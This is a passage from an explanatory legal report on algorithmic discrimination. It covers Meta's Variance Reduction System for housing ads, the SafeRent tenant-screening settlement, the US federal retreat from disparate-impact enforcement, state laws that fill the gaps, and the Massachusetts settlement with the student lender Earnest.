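The system begins with the *eligible audience*, which is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting choices and has seen at least one ad of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. It weights these people by how many ads they saw, so if women saw half of all the ads shown to this audience, women's eligible share is 50%.

Next, Meta needs to know which groups people belong to. It uses the sex they put in their profiles. It doesn't hold data on race, so it estimates race from a person's surname and the racial makeup of the area where they live, a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. Meta uses the estimates only to produce group totals and adds random noise to the totals to protect privacy.

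As an ad runs, the system counts its *impressions*, the times it appears on someone's screen, and calculates each group's share. The *variance* is half the sum of the gaps between each group's eligible and actual shares. In an example from Imana and colleagues, men and women each have an eligible share of 50%, but men receive 40% of the impressions and women 60%. The variance is ½ × (0.10 + 0.10) = 0.10, or 10%, which means a tenth of the impressions would have to move from women to men to match the eligible audience.

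The system moves them by changing the ad's bids. Whenever a user is about to see an ad, Meta holds an automatic auction among the ads competing for that space. An ad's value in the auction is its bid multiplied by the estimated chance that the user will respond, plus a quality score. Suppose, on an arbitrary scale, that a housing ad has a bid of 5, a 2% chance of a click and a quality score of 0.03. Its value is 5 × 0.02 + 0.03 = 0.13, and it loses to an ad worth 0.14. If the system multiplies the bid by 1.2, the value rises to 0.15 and the housing ad wins.

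A machine-learning model raises or lowers each bid. It receives a numerical summary of the user and the latest variance figures, but not the user's race or sex, and predicts which adjustment will bring the ad's actual audience closer to its eligible audience. The legal value of this indirect method is uncertain. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out that if the system achieves its goal, the effect is the same as if it had used race and sex directly.

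### Targets and reported compliance

The targets set the share of housing ads that must have a variance of no more than 10%, and the share that must have a variance of no more than 5%. They rose in three stages during 2023, as the Justice Department (2023) told the judge. The table gives the first and last stages for ads with more than 1,000 impressions, the vast majority of Meta's housing ads. The results come from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024).

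| Variance no greater than | Target by April 2023 | Target by December 2023 | Result, May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% by sex | 82.6% of ads | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| 5% by sex | 73.2% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| 10% by estimated race or ethnicity | 72.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| 5% by estimated race or ethnicity | 54.3% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta also beat a slightly lower set of targets for all ads with at least 300 impressions.

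These thresholds are looser than they look. In an evenly split audience, a variance of 10% means that one group gets 40% of the impressions and the other 60%, a ratio of 0.67. If the four-fifths rule applied to ads, that ratio would fall well short of it. A variance of 5% gives a ratio of 0.82, which would just pass. Small groups have even less protection. If Black users make up 10% of the eligible audience and an ad reaches none of them, its variance is 10%, so it still counts towards the looser target. The system also corrects only what Meta's algorithms do within the audience the advertiser has picked. If a landlord advertises in an area where nearly every user is white, an ad that only white users see can meet the target.

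Meta paid Guidehouse, a consulting firm it had proposed and the Justice Department had accepted, to review its compliance every four months. Guidehouse recalculated the percentages from totals that Meta supplied for each ad, and its figures matched Meta's exactly. It also created artificial data to test Meta's method and examined problems such as undersized samples and the exclusion of impressions when Meta did not know a user's sex or area. It concluded that none of these problems could have turned a failure into a pass.

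Imana and colleagues object that the reviewer had no direct access to Meta's internal data and ran no test ads, so it had limited ability to check whether the totals matched what users had actually seen. The agreement did allow the reviewer to request anything it considered necessary, with the court settling disputes. Still, the matching percentages are better evidence that Meta calculated correctly than that its records were accurate.

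### An outside test of the system

Imana and colleagues tested the system without Meta's help. They bought pairs of identical ads for golf, a hair product, university courses and the like, and labelled one ad in each pair as a housing ad so that Meta would apply VRS to it. Each ad ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget. The audiences came from North Carolina's voter records, which list race and sex, and contained equal numbers of Black and white men and women. The researchers ran 18 pairs to measure race and 18 to measure sex.

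Without VRS, the racial variance was above 10% in all 18 pairs. With VRS, it was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. The effect by sex was much smaller, because 15 of the 18 ads were already below 5% without VRS. Some ads would therefore have met the targets anyway, which is a reason not to treat Meta's compliance figures as a measure of improvement.

The researchers could not see the eligible shares that Meta used, so they estimated them by averaging the results of the ads that ran with VRS. This weakens the test, because ads measured against their own average were bound to look fairly close to the target. But ads for very different products ended up with much the same racial mix once the system was on, which is good evidence that VRS altered delivery.

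It is less clear that anyone saw more opportunities as a result. With VRS on, ads reached 9.8% fewer different people on average, and reaching 1,000 people cost 12% more. For the hair product, which the researchers had expected Meta to show mostly to Black women, both groups being compared saw less of the ad in four of six pairs. Imana and colleagues call this levelling down, where the gap closes because the better-served group loses and nobody gains.

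The settlement's terms permit this because they measure shares of impressions and set no minimum for the number of people an ad reaches. In an extreme case, Meta could show an ad once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman, and record a variance of zero. The targets also count every ad equally, regardless of how many impressions it receives. In a sample of about 33,000 political ads, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of the impressions. If housing ads are similar, Meta could meet the 81% target for race while leaving most impressions uncorrected. Imana and colleagues describe this as a gap in the terms but do not show that Meta has exploited it.

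They also tried a simpler method, dividing the $20 budget equally among Black men, Black women, white men and white women and running a separate campaign for each. In the great majority of tests, this reached more people in every group than VRS did. The extra cost of VRS therefore results partly from Meta's design. However, splitting the budget would mean sorting individual users by race and sex to target them, which is close to what the government had sued Meta for doing.

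### After June 2026

Meta's obligations ended on June 27, 2026, four years after the court approved the settlement. The agreement did not require Meta to keep VRS running after that date, and neither Meta nor the Justice Department appears to have announced whether VRS is still running. The Justice Department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc*, was last updated in January 2025 and lists five reports by Guidehouse, the last covering the summer of 2024.

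The government gave up its existing claims when Meta started using VRS. It also promised not to bring a related housing case while the agreement lasted. That promise has expired, so the government could sue over later conduct, but it would have to prove its case from the beginning.

### Louis v. SafeRent

In spring 2021 Mary Louis, a Black woman, learned by email that a "third-party service" had denied her tenancy at an apartment in Massachusetts (Associated Press, 2024). The service included a score from SafeRent. Louis became the lead plaintiff in a 2022 class action alleging that the score discriminated by race and income.

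Her complaint was about SafeRent's algorithm, which did not take housing vouchers into account when scoring applicants. A housing voucher is a public subsidy that a housing authority pays directly to the landlord. On average it covers more than 73% of the rent, according to Cohen Milstein, a law firm that represented the plaintiffs. On an apartment costing $2,000 a month, a voucher of that size would leave the tenant paying about $540. A score that ignores the voucher can therefore make the tenant look like a much greater risk to the landlord than she is. Landlords could not adjust the score. The plaintiffs argued that the scoring had an adverse impact on Black and Hispanic applicants.

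Louis had two advantages over Derek Mobley, whose suit against Workday is unresolved. The email told her that an outside service had been involved, and her lawyers could name a specific flaw in the score. Correcting that flaw by counting the voucher was also an obvious less discriminatory alternative.

SafeRent agreed to pay $2.275 million, of which $1.75 million went into a fund for class members, according to Jurimatic's *Mary Louis, et al. v. SafeRent Solutions, LLC, et al*. A federal judge approved the settlement on November 20, 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *SafeRent Final Approval Order* (2024), the settlement covered voucher holders in Massachusetts, including a class of Black and Hispanic applicants who had lost housing because of their scores since May 2020.

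The settlement also restricts the score for five years, until about November 2029. Landlords who use the SafeRent scoring model called "affordable" no longer receive a score or a recommendation to accept or decline. Those who use its other models must certify that an applicant does not have a voucher before they can get a score, according to Bloomberg Law's *SafeRent's $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening Tool Suit Approved* (2024). SafeRent can introduce a replacement score only if the National Fair Housing Alliance or a similar organisation approves it. This approval requirement works like a small private licence, so the lawsuit produced an ex ante rule.

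The settlement did not require SafeRent to add vouchers to its formula. The company can still score applicants without vouchers, and the restrictions don't help any whom the score treats unfairly for other reasons. SafeRent admitted no fault. According to ABC News' *Class action lawsuit on AI-related discrimination reaches final settlement*, the company said that it "continues to believe the SRS Scores comply with all applicable laws" but that litigation was slow and expensive.

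### What made the remedies possible

Both settlements set requirements that someone could check. Meta had to meet a numerical target. SafeRent was prohibited from including a score in a voucher holder's report, which someone can check without statistics. An instruction to "avoid discrimination" would have given both companies far more room to argue about whether they had complied.

Meta's agreement also specified what would happen if the company missed a target, which many of the bills on algorithmic discrimination leave out. Meta had to explain the likely cause and say how it would meet the target in the next four months. After two misses in a row, the government could begin a dispute process that ended before the judge, who could impose any remedy the law allows. These terms amount to a full duty to remedy, and they worked partly because Meta controls the auction and could carry them out.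 One change to its software altered delivery for every housing advertiser in the country, without the advertisers having to do anything.

The government's bargaining position also helped. HUD had already investigated and brought charges, and the talks about targets took place under the threat of a trial.

These changes came late. Facebook had faced complaints about discriminatory advertising since 2016, according to Reuters (2022), and the full targets took effect at the end of 2023. SafeRent's restrictions came three and a half years after Louis's rejection. People who never saw an ad for a home they could have rented got nothing from the Meta settlement, and identifying them would be nearly impossible.

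The settlements bind only the companies that signed them, so other advertising platforms and tenant-screening firms can carry on as before. Later plaintiffs also cannot cite either case as a ruling that such systems are illegal. These limits largely follow from getting a remedy without a trial. If the Justice Department had pursued its case against Meta to a judgment, it might have won a precedent, but VRS would have arrived later, or perhaps not at all if the department had lost.

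A future defendant may also be less willing to accept terms like Meta's. VRS measures results by estimated race and adjusts them. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* warns that such rules could face constitutional challenges, especially after the Supreme Court's 2023 decision against race-conscious university admissions. Meta consented, so no court had to decide the constitutional question.

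### Do settlements deter other companies?

When the Justice Department and Meta agreed on the targets, the department said that monitoring Meta should "send a strong signal to other tech companies". The available evidence suggests that the signal has been weak.

One reason is that such cases are rare. Chien, Zink and Chen (2025), in *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination*, searched legal databases, government websites and the wider web for American enforcement actions over algorithmic discrimination. By May 2025 they had found 15, including private lawsuits and complaints to regulators. They probably missed some, but so few cases would not alarm a company weighing its chances of facing one. The penalties were also modest. Meta's fine was trivial for a company of its size, and having to build VRS and submit to years of review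 was probably a greater deterrent. Counting cases can't settle whether lawsuits deter companies, though, because a company that quietly fixes its system to avoid one leaves no public record.

Meta's settlement covered only housing ads, but the company voluntarily extended VRS to job and credit ads, where it had no binding targets. Imana and colleagues ran their hair-product ad under all three labels. The audience was 43–44% Black when the ad was labelled as housing. Under the job and credit labels it was 55–60% Black, not far from the 60–65% reached with no correction, and the variance stayed above 10%. The evidence is thin, since this was one ad tested on three audiences, but it suggests that the settlement had much less effect on ads it did not cover, even within the same company. A separate complaint by the group Real Women in Trucking alleges that Meta's delivery of job ads discriminates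 by gender and age.

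## The US federal withdrawal from disparate-impact enforcement

HUD, rather than an individual looking for housing, started the case against Meta, and a similar case is now unlikely. Since April 2025, the federal agencies that enforce discrimination law have been giving up disparate-impact claims, which suit most algorithmic discrimination because they need no proof of intent. Congress has not repealed any of the laws, and how much protection remains depends on whether the ban on unintended discrimination comes from a statute, a court ruling or only an agency regulation, and on who besides the government can sue.

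### From the executive order to the agencies

On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to end disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The order directed every agency to give such enforcement a low priority. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025), the order also required a review of all pending investigations, lawsuits and consent judgments (settlements that a court can enforce) that relied on disparate-impact theory. Meta's settlement relied in part on that theory and had 14 months left to run.

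The EEOC then adopted an enforcement plan that ended its disparate-impact investigations, as Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* recounts. Kalpana Kotagal, the only commissioner appointed by a Democrat, objected that employers were relying more and more on AI tools that can contain "inherent biases".

The agency may also lose some of its own data. Greene (2026), in *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*, reported that the EEOC voted 2–1 in July to propose ending a report that larger employers have filed since 1966. The report counts workers by sex, race and ethnicity in ten broad job categories. It covers employees, not applicants, so it doesn't show selection rates, but investigators can use it to identify employers whose workforces differ in makeup from their competitors'.

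The withdrawal has gone furthest where the ban on disparate impact rested on a regulation that an agency could rewrite.

| Area | Basis of the ban on disparate impact | Who can enforce it | Federal position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment: race, sex, religion, national origin | Title VII, as amended in 1991 | Applicants and workers; federal agencies | Statute unchanged; EEOC investigations ended |
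| Employment: age | Supreme Court ruling of 2005 | Workers, and in some courts applicants; the EEOC | Ruling unchanged; EEOC investigations ended |
| Housing | Supreme Court ruling of 2015 | Home-seekers; HUD and the Justice Department | HUD has proposed removing its regulation |
| Credit | A regulation based on reports by congressional committees | Borrowers, if courts still accept the theory; federal agencies | Regulation removed in July 2026; two lawsuits against the change |
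| Programmes that receive federal money | Agencies' regulations | Federal agencies only | Justice and Education departments have removed theirs; HUD has proposed to |

### The credit rule

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids discrimination against loan applicants based on race, sex, age and several other traits. The Act doesn't mention effects, but when Congress rewrote it in 1976, a Senate committee wrote in its report that courts and agencies could look at the effects of a lender's practices and should take *Griggs* as a guide. The Federal Reserve relied on that report, and a similar one from the House, when it wrote an "effects test" into Regulation B, the main set of rules under the Act. The official commentary added that borrowers could challenge even neutral factors in a credit-scoring system.

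The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has removed the disparate-impact test from Regulation B, which it took over in 2011. It published the final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), on April 22, and the rule took effect on July 21. The bureau made no changes to its proposal after receiving about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*.

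The bureau argues that the credit law does not support disparate-impact liability because it lacks the language about results that the Supreme Court has looked for when finding such liability in other statutes. That reading is reasonable, and the Court has never ruled on the question. But there is fairly direct evidence that Congress intended otherwise in 1976, and the regulation contradicted the bureau's current reading for nearly 50 years. Judges no longer have to defer to the bureau, so a borrower can still sue and argue that its reading is wrong. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reported that one of the country's oldest civil rights groups had sued to overturn the rule, the second such challenge.

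Even if the challengers win, lenders may keep some protection for what they do before the ruling. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act shields a lender that acts in good faith in conformity with an official rule, even if a court later strikes the rule down. A lender whose scoring model produces an unjustified disparity could at least raise that defence. Mortgages are less affected because the Fair Housing Act also covers them. The larger gap is in car loans, credit cards and small-business loans.

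### *Sandoval* and the rules that only agencies could enforce

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination by race, colour or national origin in any programme that receives federal money. The statute covers only intentional discrimination, but for decades federal agencies' regulations under it also barred methods with a discriminatory effect.

Martha Sandoval sued Alabama for giving its driving-licence test only in English. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled against her without deciding whether the policy had an unlawful effect. It reasoned that private people can sue to enforce Title VI, but that Title VI prohibits only intentional discrimination. Private people could not sue to enforce the regulations under it, because those also prohibited policies with discriminatory effects. The Court assumed that the regulations were valid, so they remained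 in force, with federal agencies as their only enforcers.

On December 10, 2025, the Department of Justice (2025) deleted the effects provisions from its Title VI regulations. It did not invite public comment first, according to Pillsbury's *US DOJ Rescinds Disparate Impact Rule*. Before the change, if a police force with a Justice Department grant used patrol software that concentrated officers in Black neighbourhoods without adequate justification, residents could complain to the department, which could investigate and ultimately withdraw the money. Now they would have to prove intent. *Sandoval* prevents them from suing over the effect themselves, so nobody can bring that claim under federal law.

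The Education Department rescinded its disparate-impact rule in July 2026, as ABC News reported in *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). HUD (2026) proposed in August to do the same for programmes it funds. It said *Sandoval* had produced "incongruent enforcement", because HUD could pursue unintentional discrimination but private plaintiffs could not. The proposal would remove this difference by stopping HUD from pursuing such discrimination too.

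HUD proposed in January to remove its separate regulation on disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act, but that regulation matters less because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Act itself allows such claims. Tenants can also bring them without the government, as Mary Louis did against SafeRent, but they lose an agency willing to start a case when no tenant knows about the discrimination. The government could still charge a platform like Meta with disparate treatment by alleging that it deliberately sorted users by protected traits, but that theory would not cover a system that produced the same result from neutral data.

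### The Justice Department's opinion

Employment law is the hardest area of disparate-impact law for the executive branch to change, because Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII. The EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, asked the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, whether those provisions were constitutional as the EEOC interpreted them. The office answered on June 9, 2026, that they were not, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*.

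Its argument starts from the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, which forbids the government to discriminate by race or to push private parties into doing so. Almost any job requirement will produce a disparity for some group. If that disparity exposes an employer to a lawsuit, and the employer can defend itself only with an expensive study, the cheapest protection is to hire in a way that avoids the disparity. The EEOC's guidelines list between 19 and 34 items of "essential" documentation for such a study, depending on its type. On this view, an employer that hires by race to avoid a lawsuit has discriminated intentionally, and the government has caused it to do so.

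The Supreme Court raised the same worry in 1989, when it warned that employers held liable for raw statistics might find quotas their only practical option. In its 2015 housing decision, it said that basing liability on a statistical disparity alone would raise "serious constitutional questions". The office also relied on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Court limited part of the Voting Rights Act to circumstances that strongly suggest intentional discrimination. It proposed reading Title VII the same way, so that a disparity would no longer be unlawful in itself but would still count as evidence of hidden intent.

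To get there, the office kept the three-step test but tightened each step:

- **Cause.** The plaintiff must show that a specific practice of the employer caused the disparity. She must allege facts that make this plausible at the outset, and prove it later.
- **Business necessity.** The employer need show only that the practice is a rational, convenient or helpful way to serve a valid business purpose. Courts should presume that tests and similar selection procedures are related to the job.
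- **Alternatives.** The plaintiff must prove that another practice would work equally well with a smaller disparity, at no greater cost or burden. If its cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, she loses.

These limits would end most cases against a hiring screen like the one with an impact ratio of 0.75 for women. A plausible link between the score and the job would be enough to justify the screen, even without data showing that high scorers sell more. Barocas and Selbst feared that employers could justify a model merely by showing that it predicts well, and the opinion would require little proof even of that. The rejected applicant could still offer a retrained model with a ratio of 0.89, but the employer could answer that retraining costs money. The demand for facts about causation at the outset may hurt applicants most, because the supplier or the employer usually has those facts.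 A judge dismissed Derek Mobley's first complaint against Workday partly for lack of them.

The office did not extend its reasoning to disparate-impact claims under the age statute, because the Constitution permits classifications by age far more readily than those by race. The collective of more than 15,000 people in Mobley's case is pursuing an age claim.

### The reply from former officials

On July 1 a group of former federal officials and practitioners, including the former EEOC chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, published a rebuttal, which Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) summarises. They argued that Title VII has never been only about motive and has also barred practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities since 1964. They accused the office of relying on an opinion by Justice Scalia in *Ricci v. DeStefano* that no other justice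 joined, and of ignoring how the majority reconciled the statute's two prohibitions. They said *Callais* concerned deliberate racial line-drawing in congressional districts and has little bearing on hiring. They also called disparate impact "one of the few legal guardrails" that make employers check automated tools, and said the office's opinion seemed designed to let employers use such tools without validating them.

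The former officials have the stronger reading of the statute. In 1989 the Supreme Court left the burden of persuasion on the plaintiff at the second step, but in 1991 Congress overrode that ruling and made the employer prove business necessity. A presumption that tests are job related undoes most of that change. *Griggs* also poses a problem for the office, because the Supreme Court held the company liable even though the lower courts had found no discriminatory intent. The office answers that Duke Power's conduct was suspicious enough to suggest intent. It was, but the Court said that good intent would not make the tests lawful.

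The constitutional argument is harder to dismiss, since the Supreme Court has repeatedly put off deciding it and *Callais* suggests the Court has some sympathy for it. It is weakest on the facts. The former officials complained that the office gave no evidence that the law pushes employers into race-based decisions. For algorithms, that pressure looks slight, since Chien and colleagues found only a handful of enforcement actions, which would give a company little reason to adopt a quota.

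### Whom the opinion binds

Executive agencies treat the office's opinions as binding. The federal personnel agency, OPM, has already removed references to the EEOC's guidelines on selection procedures from its own hiring regulations. Those guidelines contain the four-fifths rule. They were still in force in autumn 2026, but the EEOC had sent the White House a proposal to withdraw them, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Courts could still use the four-fifths rule after a withdrawal.

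The opinion does not bind judges or change the statute, so applicants can still bring disparate-impact suits under Title VII. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) predicts that employers will use the department's arguments in these suits, which would allow courts to test them.

A private suit is still a poor substitute for one brought by an agency. If the EEOC closes an applicant's file, she gets a letter allowing her to sue on her own. The agency can subpoena an employer's records while it investigates, but she usually sees them only if her complaint survives a motion to dismiss.

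### Correcting a disparity after *Ricci*

The law also limits what a company may do when it tests its software and finds a disparity. The leading case is *Ricci*, over New Haven's promotion exams for firefighters. On the exam for lieutenant, 25 of 43 white candidates passed, against 6 of 19 Black candidates and 3 of 15 Hispanic ones. The impact ratios were 0.54 for Black candidates and 0.34 for Hispanic candidates, far below the four-fifths threshold. The Supreme Court ruled that the city should not have discarded the results, because such ratios establish only the first step of a disparate-impact case. The city also needed strong evidence that the exams were unrelated to the job, or that it had turned down an equally good alternative, and the Court found neither.

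A company whose bias audit reports only selection rates and impact ratios would be in the same position as New Haven. If it found a ratio of 0.75 for women and began overriding the software in their favour, it would have little evidence on the points that decided *Ricci*. The simplest correction, a lower pass mark for women, is unlawful regardless of the evidence, because since 1991 Title VII has banned adjusting test scores or using different cut-offs by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

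Retraining the software before the next vacancy is safer under the narrow reading of *Ricci* that Kim and others prefer. The Office of Legal Counsel, however, argues that even a neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose was to alter the racial balance, which could cover retraining a model to narrow a racial gap. This is hard to reconcile with the third step of the statutory test, because an employer could be liable for refusing a less discriminatory alternative and also for adopting it *because* it was less discriminatory. *Ricci* does not settle the matter, since the Court declined to say whether the Constitution permits race-based corrections even when the evidence is strong.

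At the end of June 2026 the EEOC made correction even riskier by withdrawing its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action, which had encouraged employers to examine their practices for adverse impact and take reasonable steps against it, including steps that took account of race or sex. An employer that followed the guidelines in good faith had a defence if other workers sued. That defence ended on July 6, according to Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026). The Supreme Court decisions that allow some voluntary affirmative action remain in force, though the department has hinted that it considers them outdated.

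Employers are much freer to correct disparities by age or disability. Younger workers have no claim under federal law when an employer favours older ones, nor do people without disabilities when it favours disabled people. An employer worried by the allegations against Workday could therefore correct an age disparity with little fear of a suit like *Ricci*.

### Fewer reasons to test

Voluntary testing depends on what a company expects to gain from it. In a hypothetical case, a company thinks there is a one-in-three chance that its software has a serious disparity, that an uncorrected disparity has a 5% chance of leading to a lawsuit, and that the lawsuit would cost $3 million. A test that let the company fix the problem would save it about $50,000 on average. If the chance of a lawsuit falls to 1%, the saving falls to $10,000, and a $30,000 audit would cost more than it saves. Companies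 also test to protect their reputations or satisfy customers, but the fear of being sued for correcting a disparity and the risk that a plaintiff will later obtain the test results both discourage testing.

The Justice Department regards testing for disparities as part of the problem. In explaining its Title VI rule, it listed impact analyses among the burdens of liability and argued that they force organisations to consider race. The June opinion makes a similar point in a footnote: an employer often cannot know whether it has a disparity until it looks, so the guidelines bring race into nearly every employment practice. The premise is correct, but it is also the main reason for requiring audits, because a disparity nobody has measured can continue indefinitely. The department has not been entirely consistent. Pillsbury points out that in July 2025 the attorney general recommended that organisations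 receiving federal money evaluate the racial impact of their neutral criteria.

Laws that require audits still produce them, whatever the federal agencies do, but the results matter less if few people will sue over them. Where an audit law doesn't itself require companies to fix the problems an audit finds, liability gives them a reason to act on a bad result, and most of that liability now has to come from private plaintiffs and the states.

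### States that kept or extended liability

On September 17, 2026, 14 state attorneys general issued guidance affirming that federal and state civil rights protections remain enforceable and that their offices will keep enforcing them, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance's *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (2026). The guidance covers housing, lending, employment, education and healthcare. Some states also have their own laws that fill specific gaps in federal protections.

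The Illinois Civil Rights Act of 2003 forbids state and local government bodies to use methods that have the effect of discriminating by race, colour, national origin or gender, and lets the people affected sue. Residents who objected to a police force's patrol software would therefore have a claim under state law that federal law has not offered since *Sandoval*. Illinois has also amended its Human Rights Act to prohibit employers, from January 1, 2026, from using AI that has a discriminatory effect in decisions such as hiring or promotion. The amendment also bans using postcodes as a stand-in for protected traits and requires employers to give notice that they use AI.

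New Jersey adopted detailed disparate-impact regulations in December 2025, days after the Justice Department deleted the disparate-impact provisions from its Title VI rules. The regulations implement the state's Law Against Discrimination and cover employment, housing and lending, so New Jersey borrowers' protection under state law does not depend on how the CFPB interprets the federal credit law. They also address automated tools directly.

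California's employment regulations on automated decision systems, in force since October 1, 2025, do the most to reward testing. In a discrimination case, evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, is relevant to the claim and to any defence. A court can consider how good and how recent the testing was, what it covered, what it found and how the employer responded. Recent testing and fixes can help an employer, but they are not a complete defence. An employer that found a disparity and ignored it may be in the weakest position. The regulations therefore give employers a stronger reason to fix disparities than a bare audit requirement does, though they impose no formal duty to do so. Employers must also keep data from these systems for four years, which makes it more likely that a rejected applicant's lawyer will have it to analyse.

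A company that hires in California therefore has reason under state law to test its hiring software for discrimination and respond to the results, but federal law gives it reason to be careful about how it responds. Its safest course is probably to test the software before using it, remove features that have little to do with the job, and record the business reason for each change. It can then defend those changes without relying on race or sex.

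State protection is also limited, because applicants in other states may have nothing similar and state agencies need staff for cases that federal agencies used to bring. The 2025 executive order also told the attorney general to examine whether federal authority overrides state laws on disparate impact, as the National Association of Realtors' *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability* explains. The constitutional argument is a more serious threat because equal protection binds states as well as the federal government. If the Supreme Court accepted that liability for effects alone coerces employers into racial discrimination, the laws of Illinois, New Jersey and California would be open to the same challenge.

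## Lending models: investigators and monitors with access

A state attorney general can investigate a lender without waiting for a rejected borrower to sue. In Massachusetts, such an investigation led to a 2025 settlement with the student lender Earnest. Another company, Upstart, let an outside law firm test its lending model for about three years under an agreement with two advocacy groups. Both the state and the law firm saw material that no borrower could have obtained, but only the state's investigation produced terms that a court can enforce.

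### Who can demand a lender's records

Agencies can use subpoenas and civil investigative demands to make a company disclose data, as Chien and colleagues note in their review of enforcement actions. A civil investigative demand is an order to produce documents, answer questions or testify, and an agency can issue one before suing. Regulators also routinely examine many lenders, and a company can agree to a monitor.

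| Route | What has to come first | Who can then require a change |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange of evidence in a lawsuit | Usually a complaint that survives a motion to dismiss | The judge |
| Subpoena or civil investigative demand | Usually a complaint, or an official's belief that someone may have broken the law | A judge, if the agency sues and wins; otherwise the company has to agree |
| Routine examination | No suspicion, but the agency must have authority to supervise the company | The supervising agency |
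| Monitor accepted by agreement | No suspicion, but the company must consent | Whoever the agreement names, if anyone |

An investigator needs very little suspicion to issue a demand. Massachusetts law lets the attorney general investigate when she believes a company has acted unlawfully. The CFPB needs only reason to believe that the recipient has information relevant to a violation, even if someone else committed it. In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the Supreme Court accepted that an agency may investigate just to make sure a company is obeying the law.

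Federal agencies can examine banks without suspecting them of wrongdoing, and the CFPB's authority also covers private student lenders and some other nonbank lenders. An examiner can therefore ask for a model's test results before anyone has complained. Employers face no general equivalent of these examinations in hiring. Examiners keep their findings confidential, however, and they look for what the law forbids, so federal examiners have had less reason to ask lenders about disparities since the CFPB removed the disparate-impact test from its credit rules in July 2026.

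Some companies volunteer data in return for legal certainty. In 2017 Upstart received a "no-action letter" from the CFPB, an assurance that the regulator did not plan to act against its model. According to the Chicago Fed's *Recent Fair Lending Developments*, Upstart in exchange gave the CFPB figures comparing its model's results with those of a hypothetical traditional model. The CFPB (2017) kept its right to examine and investigate the company.

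### Earnest: what the state found

Earnest makes and refinances private student loans. The Massachusetts attorney general investigated its lending and advertising under section 6 of the state's consumer protection law, which allows her to examine documents and take testimony. The settlement, her office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, does not describe any particular demand and acknowledges that Earnest assisted the investigation. The allegations draw on staff messages, written lending policies and the inputs to Earnest's scoring models.

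One of those inputs was the Cohort Default Rate, the average rate at which a college's former students default on their loans. Earnest used it to score people who wanted to refinance, so two borrowers with the same income and repayment record could get different scores because of where they had studied. The state alleged that this was more likely to penalise Black and Hispanic applicants than white ones, in both approvals and loan terms. Until June 2023, Earnest also automatically rejected anyone who was neither a citizen nor a green card holder, before considering whether they could repay.

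People had also shaped the models in less visible ways. Until 2018, Earnest's staff could override a model's recommendation, and they had a five-page list of factors to consider but no policy on how to weigh them. An employee could offer better terms to someone with a job at a top law firm, whatever the score. In messages, staff discussed individual colleagues' biases. According to the state, Earnest then designed its model for new student loans at least partly to replicate its refinancing decisions. Barocas and Selbst had warned about this kind of training, which treats people's past judgments as correct.

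Rejected borrowers had little chance of finding any of this out. Federal law entitled them to the specific reasons for a rejection, but Earnest's employees had to choose reasons from a menu that, in some versions, left out educational variables. If the true reason was missing, they picked another. Earnest later used a model to generate the reasons, and when that failed, an employee had to supply one without seeing why the lending model had declined the application. A borrower whose college had lowered her score could have received a notice listing a different reason, which would have left her with no grounds to suspect the variable she would need to name in a lawsuit.

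The state also alleged that Earnest had never tested its models for disparate impact, and it treated that failure as an unfair practice in its own right. This theory is useful to investigators because it is easier to prove that a company ran no tests than to prove what the tests would have found. It also rests on state consumer law, but the state tied the duty to test partly to the federal credit statute, and a lender could now argue that the statute requires less.

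### What Earnest has to do

Earnest denied the allegations and agreed to pay $2.5 million, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). The money went to the state, and the attorney general decides whether any of it reaches borrowers.

Earnest can no longer use the Cohort Default Rate or a college's rank in its models, reject people automatically for lacking a green card, or ask applicants for access to their social media accounts. It must test its lending models every year and after certain events, such as an update or a credible complaint from an employee. It must also set up an internal oversight team and keep an inventory of every model, with its training data, settings, dates of use and test results. It must keep records of individual decisions for four years.

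The state's access also continues. Earnest had 180 days to review its own compliance, another 90 to correct any problems and 60 more to report on what it had done. It must then submit three annual reports, and the attorney general can ask for raw data on Massachusetts customers. If she thinks Earnest has broken the terms, she must raise the matter with the company before going to court.

These terms require Earnest to retrain or otherwise modify its models to comply with fair-lending law, but they set no numerical target like those in Meta's settlement. If a test showed an impact ratio of 0.85 for Black applicants, Earnest and the state could disagree about whether the law required any change. The ban on the Cohort Default Rate probably changed little, since Earnest had dropped that variable in September 2017, almost eight years before the settlement. The state published no approval rates,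 so the public cannot tell how large the disparity was or whether it has since narrowed.

### Upstart: access by agreement

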